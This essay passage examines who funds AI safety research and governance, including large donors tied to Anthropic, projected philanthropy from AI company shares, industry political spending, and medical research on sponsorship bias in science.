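Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, says that he is also an observer on Anthropic's board and the main funder of SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its methods. The article notes that SaferAI has downgraded companies three times, so it does not simply favour them, but argues that in medicine such an arrangement would have to be disclosed whatever the ratings were. That standard is reasonable, and Epoch AI failed to meet it when it kept quiet about OpenAI's payment for FrontierMath.

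Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic shares into a non-profit vehicle, according to his representatives. This means he no longer profits from them personally, but if the shares pay for grants, the recipients still have a financial interest in Anthropic's value.

That interest is about to become much larger. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Semafor in September 2026 that wealth from AI could add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026) stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that this was a projection and depended on Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic has since done so. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026), it had promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new public benefit fund, a stake worth about $100 billion if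 the company reached a value of $2 trillion. Its seven co-founders also say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

Berger's figure covers all causes, and AI governance will get only a fraction of it. But even 1 per cent would be $400 million a year, more than thirty times what GovAI spent in 2025. Redwood Research, one of two organisations that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, runs largely on Coefficient Giving's money. Stan points out that if the next wave of such money comes from AI shares, independent scrutiny of AI companies will be best funded when those companies are doing well.

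Giving could also shrink if AI companies lose value. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI. If a donor has $10 billion, 60 per cent of it in AI companies, and gives away 5 per cent of his wealth each year, an 80 per cent fall in those shares would cut his wealth to $5.2 billion and his annual giving from $500 million to $260 million. A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that safety funding would be worth much less in such a world anyway. That may be true if AI stops advancing, but share prices could also fall because of competition or tighter credit while the technology keeps improving.

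A donor with AI shares could in theory want weak regulation, because strict rules might reduce the shares' value. There is little sign of this so far, given that Tallinn gave more than $1 million in 2026 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the problem is cultural as well as financial, because effective altruists have too many ties to the companies and are too willing to let AI take charge of humanity's future. Williams therefore thinks humanists should lead the opposition instead. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine published by the Center for AI Safety, which Tallinn also supports, so these donors evidently fund some criticism of their own circle.

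### Industry money

The AI industry has far more money than its critics and a more direct interest in the law. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political campaign group with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta started campaign groups of its own. Nathan Leamer, whom the New York Post quoted on the dangers of "AI doomerism", runs the advocacy arm of Leading the Future.

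Curi (2026) reported in October, in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that money for safety had entered the same elections. Anthropic, an AI company, gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI regulation, so the two sides aren't simply companies and their critics. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's campaign groups did poorly in the November elections and the pro-safety ones did well, though AI was the deciding issue in few races. Transformer is a Tarbell publication, so its verdict on pro-safety groups also comes from inside the network.

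Industry spending weakens the claim that effective altruists dominate the debate, but it does not excuse secrecy on their side. A legislator who hears from a GovAI researcher and an OpenAI lobbyist usually knows who employs the lobbyist. It is harder to find out who funds the researcher, and the legislator may wrongly assume that a non-profit has no connection to an AI company.

### What research shows about sponsors

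The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined studies that compared drug and device trials by who paid for them. Trials sponsored by the manufacturer were about 27 per cent more likely to report favourable results and 34 per cent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. Standard measures of trial quality did not explain the difference. Sponsors can get a better result honestly, by comparing their treatment with a weak rival or by asking a question they expect to have a favourable answer.

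Sponsors also affect which questions researchers ask. Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, reviewed 36 articles and found that companies tend to favour research on products and activities they can sell. But in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers found that it took large sums to move American health researchers even a modest distance from their usual subjects. A donor to a new field can avoid much of that cost by using fellowships to recruit people at the start of their careers.

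Unlike drug companies, which sell what they test, Tallinn and Moskovitz do not sell forecasts of catastrophe. A closer comparison may be with researchers who believe strongly in what they study. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013) reviewed the evidence on psychotherapy and found that researchers' loyalty to a treatment correlated moderately (about 0.26) with how well it did in their trials. The cause could run either way, because people may become loyal to treatments that work. But the finding suggests that a sponsor without a product can still attract researchers who tend to find what they expect.

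For research on existential risk, the main evidence is testimony. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the field relied too heavily on one set of values, in which technological progress leads to a vast and wonderful future, and that a small, unrepresentative group was making judgements for everyone. They wanted clearer definitions, a wider range of theories and more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take.

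Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that some colleagues had urged her and her co-author not to publish. She said senior scholars had also told them privately that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy. Other readers replied that much of the resistance had been to weak arguments in the paper. Both accounts could be right, since reviewers can have sound objections and also worry about funding.

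Such a fear can have an effect even if no donor has ever punished anyone. A researcher whose only two possible employers rely on the same donor may drop a paragraph because of a 5 per cent chance of offending that donor. Readers never see the dropped paragraph, so counting published criticisms will underestimate how much the fear suppresses.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy tried to reward disagreement by offering $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One of the top prizes went to an essay arguing that interest rates showed financial markets did not expect AGI soon. This is good evidence that its staff will listen to sceptics. But a prize rewards a single essay, and a researcher who wanted to spend ten years arguing that the donors are mistaken would still have to find someone to pay their salary.
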